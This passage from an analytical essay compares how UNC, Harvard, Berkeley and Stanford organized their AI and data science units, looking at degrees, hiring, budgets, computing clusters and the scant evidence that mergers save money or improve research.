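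Jim Dean, the interim provost, later told the Faculty Council that leaders had wanted a merger they were fairly sure they could complete quickly. That explains why they left out computer science and statistics, but it doesn't really answer the complaint about consultation. The failure in 2020 did give administrators an obvious reason not to ask the faculty first. Working groups on governance and the school's identity met only after the university had made its decision.

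Abigail Allred, who led the library school's student association, said many students and professors were upset because the announcement used the word "library" only once, in the name of the existing school. Some students also wondered what would happen to people who objected to AI on ethical grounds. Diane Kelly, the library school's interim dean, replied that the core of its work wouldn't change and that a bigger school would make the work better known. Dean said that AI would be only one of the new school's subjects.

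As a compromise, UNC left "library" out of the new school's name but called one of its two divisions Information and Library Science. The other is Data Science and Society, and each has its own chair. Stanford dropped "data science" from its institute's name and didn't create a division to preserve it. UNC's approach protects a smaller field better, though the two divisions could carry on much as they did as separate schools.

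### Harvard's separate institutes

Harvard started with data science, launching a university-wide initiative in 2017 that a computer scientist and a biostatistician ran from the provost's office. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard plans significant data science institute* reported that the university hoped to turn the initiative into an institute with its own building, but hadn't committed to paying for new professors. Harvard's schools kept control of degrees and launched three master's programs.

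Francesca Dominici, one of the initiative's co-directors, argued that research on messy data needs permanent professional staff because students and postdocs keep leaving. Landay made the same argument nine years later. Harvard already employed many such staff, but they worked in separate labs and had little contact with each other. The initiative aimed to connect them and give them a proper career path.

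Harvard opened a separate institute for AI, the Kempner Institute, in 2022 with a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. The gift is spread over 15 years and averages about $33 million a year, almost as much as the original HAI's total income in fiscal 2025. According to a Yale report cited by The Harvard Crimson, $150 million of the gift is for computing, including engineers' salaries.

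Kempner gives its own members priority on its cluster, and other schools sign agreements to use it. Max Shad, who directs research engineering at Kempner, sees some advantages in this arrangement but thinks that more central coordination is long overdue and would make it easier for researchers to share data and reduce duplicated work among Harvard's computing centers.

Harvard is now moving in that direction. In September 2026 its president, Alan Garber, announced $150 million for research. The schools will distribute $100 million of it and the central administration the other $50 million. Harvard is considering spending part of the central share on GPUs, and the Kempner Institute wouldn't decide who uses them.

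Harvard's experience supports Studdert's argument that separate organizations duplicate expensive infrastructure. But it also shows that a merger isn't the only solution, because Harvard can buy a shared cluster without changing its institutes.

### Four arrangements compared

The table compares what the four arrangements allow. I have used UNC as the example of a merged school.

| | Berkeley: college | UNC: merged school | Harvard: separate institutes | Stanford: cross-campus institute |
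|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it hire faculty? | Yes, through its departments | Yes | The data science initiative had no positions in 2018 | Only jointly with departments, in most cases |
| Can it grant degrees? | Yes | Yes | No, the schools do | No |
| Does it set its own budget? | Partly, as it shares its largest department | Partly, as it relies on state money and tuition | Kempner has its own large gift | Partly, under the dean of research |
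| Does it allot computing time? | Not on the main campus cluster | No role announced | Kempner does on its own cluster | Yes, on Marlowe |

Offering degrees affects a school's funding as well as its ability to admit students. UNC's data science school had 188 students in its first year and more than 320 in its second, and its share of state funds and tuition rose from roughly $8.9 million to $10.4 million. HAI gets no comparable increase when more students want to learn about AI. It also has to find its doctoral students in departments, so it can offer a student a fellowship but can't admit a class of 20 to learn how to build large models.

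Hiring through departments is slow. Columbia University's Data Science Institute had city money for new professors, but Katz reports that working through each department's search process took several years. But professors hired this way have a permanent place in a department if the institute closes, and departments have a reason to cooperate because they gain a colleague whose salary someone else may help pay.

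Stanford has the advantage in computing. Berkeley's college is much larger than HAI, but the campus's shared cluster, Savio, belongs to a separate research computing program and is managed by staff at the nearby national laboratory, according to Berkeley Lab's *Scientific Computing Group*. Chayes would presumably have to negotiate for the kind of month-long reservation that HAI can grant. But because HAI runs Stanford's cluster and has its own research priorities, professors outside its favored projects need some assurance that they will get a fair share.

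A college is probably also harder to change or close than an institute. Berkeley needed years of faculty review and a vote of the regents to create one, whereas Stanford's dean of research can reshape or close an institute after a review. HAI is therefore easier to adapt as AI changes, but a young professor has less reason to build a career around it.

### Do mergers save money or improve research?

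None of these universities appears to have published a comparison of costs or research output before and after its reorganization. UNC's leaders said their merger was not a way to cut costs, though they acknowledged they might find some administrative savings. Berkeley's planners expected a college to cost little more to administer than the division it replaced. Both forecasts came from people who wanted the changes.

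The most useful numbers on output come from Johns Hopkins University, whose data institute was newly created rather than formed by a merger. Katz reports that 47% of the institute's applications for federal grants succeeded, compared with 27% for the university as a whole and 15% nationally. In the institute's first three years, the president and deans invested $3 million in it, and its federal grants brought in twice that amount in overhead, the part of a grant that pays for shared costs such as buildings and administration.

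The institute's apparent success may be partly due to attracting professors who were already good at winning grants, in a field that agencies were eager to fund. The university also has to spend money to support the research, so overhead isn't profit. A fairer test would follow the same professors' grants and publications for several years before and after a merger, and compare them with those of similar professors at universities without one. Stanford could start collecting this data now for the scholars in HAI and SDS.

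### What is new at Stanford

Most of HAI's parts have precedents at other universities. Cross-campus institutes, joint professorships, seed grants and staff data scientists were all common by 2018, and eight of the 20 centers Katz covered had programs for companies. Columbia's institute had about 300 affiliated professors from 12 schools. The Johns Hopkins institute ran all of its university's high-performance computing equipment, which is a precedent for putting a research institute in charge of computing.

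Stanford's decision to combine AI and data science without creating a school is more unusual. Berkeley, NYU and UNC chose organizations that teach degree students. So did the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which opened a College of Computing & Artificial Intelligence on 1 July 2026, according to UW–Madison's *The future is now* (2026). Notre Dame's approach is closer to Stanford's. Three months after Stanford's announcement, Notre Dame launched a campus-wide program for research, education and academic services, described in the university's *Notre Dame launches Data, AI, and Computing Initiative*.

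The range of work under one director also seems to be new. HAI allots time on a large cluster, requires an ethics review for its main research grants, publishes the AI Index and teaches congressional staff. None of the other organizations described here appears to do all four. But the original HAI already did the last three, and the merger added the cluster.

The original HAI was also unusual in getting its money mostly from donors and companies. In Katz's survey, universities supplied an average of 43% of a center's money, philanthropy 16% and industry 10%. Another university could copy Stanford's organizational structure fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble finding similar donors.
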